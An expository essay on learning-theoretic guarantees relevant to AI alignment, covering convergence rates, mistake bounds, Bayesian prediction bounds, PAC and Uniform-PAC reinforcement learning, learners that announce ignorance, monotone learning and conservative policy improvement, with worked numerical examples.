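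Natural policy gradient avoids this problem by rescaling the update, so that an action's score no longer moves slowly just because the action is rare. Coming within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) iterations, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.07, that is on the order of 143,000. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of two popular related algorithms, PPO and TRPO. They also see their result as a sign that regularisation may be needed, such as a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. These figures are for exact gradients, and an agent that has to estimate its gradients from experience would need many steps in the world for each iteration.

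### What a date costs in breadth

For an agent, the counterpart of a uniform error bound is a regret bound with an explicit rate. Bounds of this kind are a goal of the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of agents that would support AI alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 overview, argues that Bayes-optimality is not enough, because a Bayes-optimal agent does well on average across many possible universes, but people live in only one. The theory therefore needs guarantees for each environment separately, and these should cover both what an agent can learn and how fast. For example, if designers expect an AI system to learn human values, they have to make sure it can get enough information to do so "within a practical time frame".

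A guarantee is much easier to extend to broad classes of environments if it doesn't include a rate. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* presents a theorem that a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are, where "learnable" means that regret vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. The agent can consider more environments as its horizon lengthens, and it eventually considers each one. But there may still be no single horizon long enough to guarantee low regret across the whole class.

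Traps rule out regret bounds over the class of all computable environments, as we saw with the two worlds with opposite first moves. Kosoy's overview gives an example of a different obstacle, in an environment without traps. An agent has to guess a password, one binary digit at a time. A wrong password returns it to the start, and the right one leads to a state that pays a reward for as long as the agent stays there. A 40-digit password takes about 40 bits to describe, and someone who knows it can enter it in 40 steps. The example counts against a regret bound that depends only polynomially on these two quantities, because there are about 1.1 trillion possible passwords. An agent that tries them one by one needs on average about 2 × 10¹³ steps, or roughly 700,000 years at one step per second.

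For classification, 2⁴⁰ candidate rules would be a small class. About 4,150 examples are enough to bring the error down to 1%, with the same one-in-a-million chance of failure, because each labelled example tests every candidate at once, whereas each failed password eliminates only one possibility.

The regret bound for Markov decision processes from earlier, about dS√(At), covers the password game. But the game has a state for every partial password, so S is about 1.1 trillion. With d = 40 and two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret stays above 1 per step until about 4 × 10²⁷ steps, which is far too late to be useful.

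Convergence bounds are more useful for much smaller classes. According to Kosoy's overview, algorithms can approach Bayes-optimal behaviour in a reasonable amount of computing time when the process has few states. But these results require that the agent can always return to any state, and processes with so few states are too simple to represent a sophisticated model of the real world. If the class may contain irreversible actions, even coming close to Bayes-optimal behaviour is NP-hard, and this remains true when the agent has only a few hypotheses and none of them involves chance.

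A rate also applies only if the true environment belongs to the class, which is unlikely for an agent much smaller than the world. Researchers have a well-developed theory of what happens when this assumption fails in prediction, but they know much less about what happens in reinforcement learning. Infra-Bayesianism, one part of Kosoy's agenda, is meant to address this by using hypotheses that only partly describe the world, but *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak".

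Other agents make the assumption even harder to satisfy. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same to Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. People also remember how an agent has treated them, so an agent may be unable to undo what it does to a person. A system that learns values from people would face both difficulties, and the regret bounds for small, reversible processes don't apply to it.

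## Mistake bounds: how many errors, but not when

A mistake bound limits the total number of errors over an infinite run, but not when they occur. Unlike error-rate guarantees for classifiers, it doesn't require independent examples, and it can hold for any sequence of inputs.

### The halving algorithm

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced the standard model. In each round the learner receives an input, predicts a label of 0 or 1, and then finds out whether it was right. There is no training phase, so errors count from the first round. One fixed rule from a known class determines all the correct labels, but an adversary may choose the inputs.

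If the class is finite, the learner can keep a list of the hypotheses that agree with every label so far, and predict whatever the majority of them predict. This is the halving algorithm. When it makes an error, at least half the hypotheses on the list were wrong, and it removes them. With 1,024 hypotheses, at most 512 remain after one error, 256 after two, and one after ten. That last one is the true rule, which never leaves the list, so there is no eleventh error. In general, a class of K hypotheses allows at most log₂ K errors, and doubling the class raises this bound by one.

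A mistake bound of ten rules out an eleventh error, so an unbroken run of errors at the start can last at most ten rounds. A learner that makes an error in each of the first million rounds and only then starts running the algorithm violates the bound.

But the ten errors can come at any time. Suppose each of the 1,024 hypotheses is a setting of ten switches, and the correct labels for the first billion inputs don't depend on the switches. The hypotheses all agree on these inputs, so the learner makes no errors and learns nothing. The labels for the next ten inputs each depend on a different switch. The remaining hypotheses split evenly every time, so the learner may be wrong ten times in a row, even after a billion rounds of testing without an error. Littlestone acknowledges that "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes", and gives the example of a single input repeated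 arbitrarily many times before any new ones.

The learner can at least calculate the maximum number of errors it may still make, which is log₂ of the number of hypotheses on its list. In the example, this maximum is still ten after a billion rounds without an error.

When the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a cap on mistakes also bounds the expected error after a given number of rounds. If a learner is guaranteed to make at most M mistakes, the rule it used in a round chosen at random from the first T has an expected error of at most M/T, because the expected errors over those rounds add up to at most M. With a cap of ten mistakes and 1,000 rounds, that is 1%. But an agent's inputs are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

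### The best possible cap

The bound log₂ K is sometimes far too high. Suppose exactly one of a million boxes contains a 1 and the rest contain 0s. The bound is then 19 errors, but a learner that predicts 0 until it has found the 1 makes only one error.

To find the best cap for a class, imagine an opponent who asks questions and declares every prediction wrong. The opponent can continue only while some hypothesis in the class fits all the declared answers. The opponent's plan is a tree, with the first input at the root and two branches below each input, one for each answer. The Littlestone dimension of the class is the largest d for which some tree has d levels of questions and every sequence of d answers fits some hypothesis in the class. If such trees exist at every depth, the dimension is infinite.

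Littlestone proved that this number is the best possible cap for a deterministic learner on a finite class, and the result extends to infinite classes. No learner can guarantee fewer than d errors, because the opponent can follow the tree. To guarantee at most d, the learner computes the dimension of the class that would remain if each label were correct, and predicts the label that gives the larger dimension. The two remaining classes can't both have dimension d, since joining their trees under a common root would give a tree with d + 1 levels. Each error therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining class, which can happen at most d times.

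The ten switches have dimension ten, and the boxes have dimension one, even if there are infinitely many of them. The learner therefore makes at most one error on the boxes, whichever box holds the 1. But no fixed number of rounds guarantees that the error has already happened, since the box with the 1 may be the first input or the billionth.

### Finitely many errors, or at most M

A weaker guarantee is that the learner makes only finitely many errors on every sequence of inputs. Bousquet and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree. If there is an infinite tree, the opponent can force an error in every round. The same trees determined which classes have exponential rates in the previous section.

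A class can have trees of every finite depth without having an infinite one. Thresholds on the whole numbers, which label every number from t upwards 1 and the rest 0, are an example. To force M errors, the opponent starts with 2ᴹ possible values of t, then repeatedly asks about the middle of the range and declares the prediction wrong, which halves the range each time. This works for every M, so no finite limit on errors holds for the whole class.

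A learner can predict 0 for a number unless it has already seen a label of 1 at that number or a lower one. Each error then occurs at a lower number than the one before. If the first error is at one billion, the learner can make at most a billion errors. The total is always finite, but the opponent can make it as large as it likes by choosing the first input.

A learner does better if it instead predicts 1 unless it has seen a 0 at that number or a higher one. It errs only on numbers below t, each higher than the last, so it makes at most t − 1 errors whatever the inputs. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) studies this kind of guarantee, where the bound may depend on the true hypothesis but not on the inputs. It is achievable exactly when the hypothesis class is a union of countably many classes, each with finite Littlestone dimension.

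Lu's algorithm numbers these classes and runs the best learner for each one in the background. In each round it follows the learner with the lowest score, which is the learner's number plus its errors so far. If the truth is in class k, which has dimension d, learner k's score never exceeds d + k. The algorithm therefore follows only the first d + k learners and drops each one before it has caused more than d + k errors, so the total is at most (d + k)². If the truth is in class 1,000 and that class has dimension 10, the bound is 1,020,100 errors. Like the cap on a trader's winnings against LIA, this bound depends on a position in a list.

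Sometimes even a cap of this kind is impossible. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the truth is a secret real number, each input is a finite list of real numbers, and the label is 1 if the secret number is on the list. A learner can predict 0 until its first error and then apply the halving algorithm to the numbers on that list. If that list has a million entries, the learner makes at most 20 errors in all. But the list can be any length, and by Lu's theorem no learner has a cap that depends only on the secret number.

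Counting errors alone can refute a cap only if the cap states M. Suppose the learner guaranteed to make at most t − 1 errors has made a million, and every label so far has been 0. The guarantee may still hold, because t may be larger than a million. If the number 50 is then labelled 1, t is at most 50, so the guarantee allowed at most 49 errors and is false.

These caps also assume that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. Without that assumption, in what is called the agnostic setting, the halving algorithm can eliminate every hypothesis on its list. Lu shows that for any non-trivial class, the number of errors a learner makes beyond those of the best hypothesis must grow at least in proportion to √T over T rounds in the worst case. For countable unions of classes with finite dimension, a learner can achieve roughly this rate, with a factor that depends on the hypothesis. For all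 other classes, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

### The Bayesian version

A similar argument applies to a Bayesian predictor, which can weight its hypotheses unequally. Suppose a deterministic hypothesis with prior weight w is true, and the predictor always guesses the binary digit it considers more likely. The probability it assigned in advance to the whole sequence so far can't fall below w, because the true hypothesis alone contributes that much. Each error at least halves this probability, so there are at most log₂(1/w) errors. This bound is 100 for w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ten for 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, as before.

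If the true hypothesis is itself probabilistic, even a perfect forecaster guesses wrong sometimes. Theorists therefore compare the predictor's probabilities with the true ones. At each step, they square the difference for each possible next symbol and add up the squares. Ray Solomonoff's convergence theorem then gives, over the whole infinite run,

expected total squared error ≤ ln(1/w)

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, prove a bound of this form through a larger measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. At each step this is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the next symbol and the predicted one. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so the total after n steps is the expected logarithm of

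(true probability of the sequence)/(predicted probability of the sequence)

The predictor's probability for any sequence is at least w times the true one, so this ratio never exceeds 1/w.

With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is about 69. For binary digits, a prediction that is off by more than 10 percentage points adds more than 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 3,466. The expected number that are off by more than one percentage point is at most about 347,000.

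These are averages over possible runs, but single runs rarely do much worse. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, is at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ). With δ at one in a million, this bound is about 97.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) infers from such bounds that convergence is fast in practice if the sequence is not too complex. But simplicity limits only the number of errors, not how late they come. "A billion 0s, then 1s for ever" has a very short description, so Solomonoff induction gives it a relatively large weight and makes few errors on it. Those errors come after nearly a billion correct predictions, when the predictor gives another 0 a probability close to 1. Far larger numbers than a billion also have short descriptions, so the errors on a simple sequence can come much later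 still.

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* covers the error still to come after a given history. The bound of Lattimore and colleagues also applies here, with the true hypothesis's current weight in place of its prior weight. Once that weight reaches one half, the expected total future error is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The predictor can't calculate this bound, because doing so requires knowing which hypothesis is true.

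### Counting an agent's bad episodes

For Markov decision processes, theorists count how often the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. A cap on this count is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct", and they call algorithms that have one PAC-MDP. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, work with episodes of H steps, after each of which the agent starts again. Let N(ε) be the number of episodes, over an infinite run, in which the policy's expected reward falls short by more than ε. A PAC bound guarantees that

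N(ε) ≤ F with probability at least 1 − δ

where F is a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). All of these are available before the agent starts.

The bound covers only one value of ε, so an agent can satisfy it and still fall short by ε/2 in every episode. Many PAC algorithms behave similarly, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. Regret bounds allow infinitely many errors if the errors become rare enough. Dann and colleagues point out that in medicine, an algorithm with optimal regret could therefore give infinitely many patients the worst available treatment.

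Their fix, Uniform-PAC, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ, the cap hold for every ε > 0 at once. This implies convergence, because for any ε only finitely many episodes fall short by more than ε, and after the last of them the shortfall never exceeds ε. It also implies a regret bound of order √T. However, the guarantee doesn't determine when the last such episode occurs, and the cap can be high. The smallest process in their experiments has five states, three actions, episodes of ten steps and a maximum reward of 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for their algorithm on this process allows about 750,000 episodes that fall short by more than 1.

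The small probability δ also matters. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and an average regret that vanishes in expectation, even if it only has to handle two-armed bandits. To stay within the cap, the agent must at some point give up on an arm that looks worse. If that arm is really the better one and just had an unlucky start, the agent makes the wrong choice for ever, though such runs can be very rare.

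Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that a Uniform-PAC agent can still choose a terrible policy very late. This can happen with optimistic algorithms, which play the arm with the highest plausible reward given the evidence so far. As the margin of error for a good arm shrinks, a bad arm that the agent has rarely tried can again have the highest plausible reward, so the agent plays it.

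Liu and colleagues therefore bound the shortfall in every single round by an explicit function of the round number, again with probability at least 1 − δ. Algorithms that permanently eliminate arms once the evidence against them is strong enough can achieve this. For one such algorithm with K arms, the bound is proportional to

√(K ln(Kt/δ)/t)

With ten arms, δ at one in a million and the constant set to 1, this bound is above 1 for about the first 215 rounds and allows any behaviour until then. By round one million it has fallen to 0.017. A bound of this kind implies Uniform-PAC if it shrinks like a power of t, but some algorithms with near-optimal Uniform-PAC bounds can't achieve the best possible rate per round. Limiting when errors can occur again takes a convergence rate, which gives, for each size of error, a round after which larger errors are ruled out.

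### Learners that announce their ignorance

A learner with a mistake bound need not give any warning before an error. The learner in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) may answer "I don't know" in any round instead of making a prediction, and it then observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. The probability that a run contains any prediction off by more than ε must be at most δ. The bound limits the number of times the learner answers "I don't know" instead of the number of mistakes.

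Their example is a bar with a group of regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner hears who is in the bar and has to predict whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars, there are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses about who the two are. The learner can keep a list of the hypotheses that fit the evidence and predict only when they all agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the outcome eliminates at least one hypothesis. It therefore says "I don't know" at most 89 times, while the halving algorithm would make at most six errors.

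So the general bound rises from log₂ K to K − 1, and for some classes the increase is unavoidable. Suppose the rule is that all the conditions in a certain subset of n yes/no conditions must be met. A learner that may guess can keep its errors to n + 1, but one that must not make errors may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2 to the power n/2 times. For n = 100, that is at most 101 errors, compared with about 10¹⁵ "I don't know" answers.

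The larger cap can still be the better guarantee. The halving algorithm's six errors are nights when a fight breaks out and the owner doesn't expect one. On the 89 nights when the other learner outputs "I don't know", the owner can take precautions, just as an agent could hand a decision to a mentor. Except with probability δ, the condition forbids even one unannounced error in any finite history. The last "I don't know" may still come after a billion predictions, but nobody will have relied on a wrong one before then.

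Announcing ignorance also helps with errors that an agent would otherwise never discover. Li, Littman and Walsh describe an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network and seeks the cheapest route. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a formula to the costs it has seen. The formula gives 14 for the top route, so the agent never tries it and never learns that it costs only 12. A "knows what it knows" learner would report that its data don't determine the cost of the top route. The agent can then provisionally assume that the unknown part costs nothing, try the route, and discover that it is cheaper.

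The algorithm Rmax explores by seeking out the unknown, which gives it a PAC-MDP bound. Exploring this way is dangerous in a world with traps, but an agent that can detect the unknown can also stay away from it or ask for help.

The guarantee for Bayesian predictors is similarly weaker when they must also calculate how wrong they might be. Lattimore and colleagues construct an upper limit on the predictor's current error that it can calculate from its observations, and that holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the expected total of the actual squared Hellinger errors is at most ln 1,024, or about 6.9. The calculated limits can add up to far more, and with δ at one in a million, the proven bound on their expected total is about 56,700. A predictor that makes predictions only when the calculated limit is below ε satisfies the definition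 of Li, Littman and Walsh.

The guarantee of accuracy holds only if the class contains the true hypothesis. If it doesn't, all the remaining hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer, which the learner will then output as certain. In the bar, this could happen if two regulars start fights. The learner can detect the problem only if the evidence eliminates every hypothesis.

### Errors that leave no trace

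The halving algorithm requires feedback on every error. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a setting where the learner does not find out about some of its errors. Each hypothesis specifies a set of possible labels, just as the laws of physics limit where a car can go next without determining what the driver will do. The learner also predicts a set. Its prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

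An overconfident prediction leaves out the outcome that occurs, so the learner notices the error. The learner may never notice an underconfident prediction, which includes an impossible outcome, because an outcome that fails to occur once might still be possible. Kosoy proves that, if the number of labels is finite, the smallest error bound a learner can guarantee over N rounds stays constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N.

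One of Kosoy's classes shows where √N comes from. In this class, infinitely many numbered machines can each output 0 or 1, except for one that can output only 1. If the learner always predicts "0 or 1", it is wrong every time the exceptional machine comes up, and no output reveals the error. If it always predicts "1", it is wrong whenever another machine outputs 0.

Over a million rounds, the learner can limit both kinds of error by predicting "0 or 1" for each machine until that machine has output 1 a thousand times without a 0, and then predicting "1" until a 0 appears. It makes at most 1,000 underconfident errors, all on the exceptional machine. Each overconfident error requires 1,000 earlier rounds on the same machine, so there are at most 1,000 of these in a million rounds. By Kosoy's lower bound, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000 errors in total. If the learner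 could see the full set of possible labels after each round, it could guarantee at most one error.

With only K = 1,024 machines, the best possible bound is 1,023 errors, and an opponent can force all of them within about 1.05 million rounds. This matches the K − 1 bound for the learner that says when it doesn't know, rather than the halving algorithm's log₂ K.

The same three growth rates occur in "apple tasting", where the learner sees the correct label only when it predicts 1, as an inspector learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) proves this for randomised learners. Kosoy proves that any apple-tasting problem can be translated into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of errors for deterministic learners. In the √N case, errors become rarer but can continue forever, so their total over an infinite run has no cap.

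### What one error can cost

A cap on the number of errors limits the total damage only if the damage from each error is also limited. If a learner makes at most ten errors and none costs more than one unit, the total is at most ten units, whenever the errors happen. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves bounds on total loss that assume nothing about the loss except that it is bounded. The episodes of Dann and colleagues meet this condition automatically, because the agent starts afresh each time and can't lose more than H in one episode.

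If the stakes rise tenfold from each error to the next, the tenth error does a billion times as much harm as the first. It then matters a great deal that the bound doesn't limit when errors occur. After a billion perfect rounds, people may trust the learner with much larger decisions than they did at the start, and it may still make all ten of its errors.

In a world without resets, PAC-MDP bounds usually judge errors from the agent's present state, as the value gap does. They therefore count no further errors once the agent is in a trap. In the two worlds with opposite first moves, every agent makes at most one error, but an agent that makes it loses a reward of 1 at every step forever.

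## Monotone improvement: never getting worse than before

A monotone learner's expected performance never gets worse as it receives more data from the same source. This rules out doing well for a billion rounds and then failing, which a mistake bound allows. Ordinary methods aren't monotone, although many people assume that all learners are. For 25 years nobody knew whether a classifier could be monotone and still approach the lowest achievable error under every distribution. Such classifiers do exist, but monotonicity alone still allows an arbitrarily long bad start.

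### Why more data can hurt

A learning curve shows a learner's expected error after each number of examples. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) gives an example where the curve rises. The learner fits a straight line through the origin by least squares. Every example has an output of 1, and nearly all have an input of 0.1, but one in 100,000 has an input of 1. If the learner sees only common examples, it gets a slope of 10, which predicts them perfectly. If its only example is a rare one, it gets a slope of 1 and predicts 0.1 for every common input instead of 1.

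Each further example increases the chance that the sample includes a rare one. Additional common examples pull the slope back towards 10, but at first too slowly to compensate. The expected squared error is about 24% higher after 101 examples than after one, and it falls again only later.

Loog and colleagues proved that for any N, however large, there is a distribution under which least squares gets worse at some point after N examples. The same is true of two other common ways of fitting a line.

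A uniform rate doesn't prevent a learner from getting worse, because its error can rise and fall beneath a bound that only falls. A learner can also be monotone without having a uniform rate. Loog and colleagues give the example of a learner that memorises the label of every input it has seen and gives all other inputs a default label. It never gets worse, but it learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen.

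*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for standard classifiers on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves were significantly ill-behaved, almost twice as many as in earlier estimates. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 58% for one kind of support vector machine. These figures overstate how often learners get worse, because they include curves that improve suddenly after a long plateau.

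In the general model of *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a curve can get worse only if the learner forgets or its environment changes. The least-squares learner keeps every example, and the source of those examples never changes. It "forgets" only in the sense that one new example can make correct predictions wrong.

### Keeping the old model until a new one beats it

In 1996 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured that no monotone classifier could approach the lowest achievable error under every distribution. The question attracted little attention until Viering, Mey and Loog asked in *Open Problem* (2019) when one more example improves a learner's expected performance.

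*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019), by the same three researchers, describes a wrapper for any classifier. In each round, the wrapper receives a new batch of examples and sets some aside for validation. It trains a new model on the rest and all earlier data, compares this model with the best one so far on the validation examples, and returns whichever did better. A stricter version switches only if a statistical test finds the new model significantly better.

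The strict version can get stuck. Suppose each validation set has four examples and the test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. The best result the new model can get is to be right about all four while the old one is wrong about all four. Two equally good models would produce this result with probability 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% limit, so the wrapper never switches, however much better the new models become. It is monotone only because it never changes, and it needs larger validation sets to keep learning.

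Viering and colleagues tested the wrapper on a least-squares classifier, using images of handwritten digits and two artificial datasets on which this classifier is known to get worse with more data. On the "peaking" data the error rises to a peak before it falls, and on the "dipping" data it is lowest at a small sample size and never returns to that level. The table gives the share of rounds in which the error rose, averaged over 100 runs.

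| Learner | Peaking data | Dipping data | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 31% | 50% | 27% |
| Wrapper, simple comparison | 23% | 37% | 12% |
| Wrapper, significance test | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Wrapper, cross-validation | 34% | 19% | 28% |
| No wrapper, tuned regularisation | 43% | 50% | 45% |

The last learner uses its validation data to choose how strongly to penalise large weights. On the peaking data and the digits, its error rose in nearly half of all rounds, yet its average learning curve fell steadily, and its error was the lowest of the five over the whole run. With the significance test, single runs almost never got worse, but the average curve wasn't entirely monotone on either artificial dataset.

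Monotone in expectation and monotone in each run are different conditions. A learner whose error fluctuates a little around a falling average satisfies the first but not the second. If every run is monotone, the average must be too, but the average can rise even when most runs are monotone. For example, if the error jumps from 10% to 60% in one run out of 100 and stays the same in the others, the average rises by half a percentage point. Viering and colleagues care more about single runs, because in practice people often get only one chance to collect data and release a model.

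Their theorem is about single runs too. If each test has a false-alarm rate of at most α, a run of n rounds is monotone throughout with probability at least

(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 5% and n = 20, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If every update has an independent 5% chance of making things worse, the chance of at least one failure in 20 updates is about 64%. For the 150 rounds of the experiments on artificial data, the theorem guarantees a monotone run with a probability of only about 1 in 2,200. The learner did much better because new models were often real improvements and the test was stricter than necessary.

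### How to build a learner that never gets worse on average

Pestov (2021), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, refuted the 1996 conjecture. His rule divides the inputs into cells and gives each cell the majority label of its examples. With fixed cells, such a rule never gets worse. But it has to split cells to learn finer patterns, and a split can raise the error even with more data.

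Suppose 20% of the wells in the eastern half of a district are contaminated and none in the western half. The best prediction is "clean" everywhere, which is wrong for 10% of wells. A learner that tests three random wells and applies the majority result to the whole district has an expected error of 12.2%. If it instead tests three wells in each half and labels the halves separately, its expected error rises to 13.1%, although it has twice as much data. Contamination is more common in the east, so a sample of three eastern wells is more likely to have a contaminated majority, and the extra errors this causes outweigh the benefit of always labelling the west correctly.

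With five wells in each half, the error would fall to 11.7%. But no fixed number of wells is always enough, because the contaminated ones may all lie in a small corner of the district, and then a split needs more data to be safe. Pestov's rule therefore splits a cell only when tests show a sufficiently even mix of both labels in it, and it waits for enough examples before updating its predictions. Over time it accepts less even mixes, so it eventually splits every cell it needs to. Pestov admits the rule is too slow for practical use.

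*Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) presents a more general method that makes any classifier monotone in expectation. Like the earlier wrapper, it trains models on more and more data and switches only when a new one looks better on fresh examples. Any such comparison has some chance of picking a worse model, and this alone could raise the expected error. To compensate, the method deliberately makes early predictions worse by having the learner guess at random with a small probability. This probability shrinks as the data grow, and the resulting drop in error offsets the expected increase from an occasional bad switch.

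For two labels, the learner guesses with probability 1/(2√n) after a test on n examples, and each test uses four times as many examples as the last. Suppose the current model has an error of 10%, and the test size grows from 100 to 400. The chance of guessing falls from 5% to 2.5%. A guess is wrong half the time, 40 percentage points more often than the model, so less guessing lowers the expected error by 2.5% of 40 points, or one point. The chance of switching to a worse model is also at most 2.5%. Such a switch raises the error by at most 40 points on average, because the learner reverses the labels of any model that appears to be worse than chance. Bad switches therefore add at most one point to the expected error, no more than the reduction from less guessing.

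Making a learner monotone slows its learning only modestly. After m examples, the monotone learner does about as well as the original did after some number between m/30 and m, plus an error term that shrinks roughly like 1/√m. It still converges, and it keeps uniform rates up to a logarithmic factor. It loses exponential rates, because the amount of guessing alone shrinks much more slowly. Bousquet and colleagues leave open whether a monotone learner can have an exponential rate, and whether the method extends to other measures of loss. Their guarantee applies to the average over runs, so a single run can still get worse.

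Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, argue that standard methods are already monotone if their hypothesis class is finite or has a finite VC dimension, but their proof shows only that a theoretical upper bound on the error is monotone. With a million hypotheses, this bound allows an excess error of at least 91% after 35 examples and at least 44% after 150. The actual error could rise from 10% to 40% between those two points without exceeding the bound. The average error did fall steadily in their experiments on three simple tasks, but a falling bound doesn't guarantee this.

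### What a ban on decline permits

The requirement that a learner never get worse is a safety property, but a learner can meet it, and converge, even if it performs badly for any finite number of examples at the start. For example, a learner could guess at random until it has seen N examples and then switch to the method of Bousquet and colleagues. Its error stays at 50% until the switch and never rises afterwards, because that method never does worse than chance, so the learner is monotone however large N is.

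The delay can also come from the problem being learned. With Devroye's ten billion boxes, the memorising learner never gets worse, but it can be wrong almost half the time after 100 million examples. Softmax policy gradient can take exponentially long to find a good policy without ever getting worse.

Monotonicity keeps a learner's expected error from rising above its starting level. A monotone learner with an expected error of 3% when people begin to rely on it will stay at or below 3%, but one that starts at chance is guaranteed only to do no worse than chance. The condition becomes useful for safety when the starting error is acceptable.

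### Starting from a policy that already works

An agent often takes over from a policy whose performance is already known, such as a hospital's current treatment rules. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced conservative policy iteration, a method for improving such a policy. A candidate policy may look better in the situations that arise under the current policy, but following it all the time might lead the agent into situations that nobody has assessed. The agent therefore follows a mixture, taking the candidate's action with a small probability α and the current policy's action otherwise.

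Let A be the candidate's average advantage, meaning how much the agent's value would change if it took the candidate's action once and then returned to the current policy. The average is over the situations that the current policy encounters. With values between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ, choosing

α = (1 − γ)A/4

raises the agent's value by at least A²/8. If A is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the agent takes the candidate's action about once in 4,000 steps, and its value rises by at least 0.00125. Repeated updates of this kind never lower the agent's expected value, as long as its estimates of A are accurate enough. The guarantee compares values from the same distribution of starting situations, so it says little about an agent that has only one life and may already have damaged its world.

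Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh (2015) proposed high-confidence policy improvement, a method that tests a new policy before anyone uses it. The method takes records of past episodes and gives more weight to those whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to choose. It uses one part of the records to find a candidate policy and the other to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with, say, 95% confidence. If this bound is below the performance the user requires, the method returns no new policy.

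The weights show how far a policy can safely move in one update. If the old policy takes some action with probability 10% and the new one with probability 50%, each occurrence of that action multiplies an episode's weight by five. Ten occurrences multiply it by nearly ten million, so a few episodes would determine the whole estimate. Abhishek Sharma and colleagues, in work published in 2025, avoid relying on sparse evidence by considering changes only in situations that appear often in the records.

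A 95% guarantee for each update has the same problem as the significance test, since 20 updates can have a 64% chance of at least one failure. To keep the total risk over those 20 updates at 5%, the designer can allow only 0.25% per update, which requires about twice as much data each time with standard confidence limits. The total can also stay at 5% over an endless series of updates if the allowed risk shrinks fast enough, for example if it is 5%/(k(k + 1)) for update k.

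These methods protect the agent's expected performance after each update. Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff, Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári (2016) instead protect its running total of reward. In their "conservative bandits", one slot machine is a known default, and the agent must always keep its total above a fixed percentage of what the default would have earned. It tries another machine only if it would still meet this requirement after a bad result. Otherwise it plays the default and builds up a reserve.

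Suppose the default pays 0.6 in every round and the agent promises 95% of that. If it plays the default for n − 1 rounds and then tries a machine that may pay nothing, it needs

0.6(n − 1) ≥ 0.95 × 0.6n

which holds only when n is at least 20. The first experiment is therefore affordable only at round 20, when the agent will have earned at least 11.4, exactly 95% of 12. If that experiment earns nothing, the next has to wait until round 40.

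This condition forbids bad prefixes. An agent that earns nothing in its first round has already violated it, and so has one that earns nothing in more than 5% of its first million rounds and the default's reward in the rest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the condition adds a moderate one-off regret of about K/(0.05 × 0.6) with K machines, or 333 for ten machines.

But the reserve grows with time. After a million rounds on the default, the agent could earn nothing for 52,631 rounds in a row without breaking its promise. If it had instead played a machine that pays 0.9 for those million rounds, it could earn nothing for about 579,000. A good beginning can therefore allow a long bad stretch later, unless the promise also covers shorter periods.

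The calculation also assumes that a failed experiment loses at most one round's reward. Suppose a machine is a trap that stops all future rewards, and an agent tries it after a million rounds. The agent's reserve delays the violation, but the agent will still break its promise 52,632 rounds later, whatever it does in the meantime.

### A chain of ever stronger learners

Vanessa Kosoy suggested in an online forum discussion how learning might remain possible in a world with traps. She imagined a sequence of learners A₀, A₁, A₂, …, each more powerful than the last. The first falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step, which is low, and runs for few enough steps T₀ that ε₀T₀ is far below 1. The next learner then takes over, and everything the first has observed helps it keep its own rate below some small ε₁. The same condition applies to every later learner.

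For example, if A₀ has a one-in-a-million chance per step of falling into a trap and runs for 10,000 steps, the risk at this stage is about 1%. If every stage had a risk of 1%, the total after 20 stages would be 18%. The risks therefore have to shrink from stage to stage. If each is half the one before, the total never exceeds 2%.

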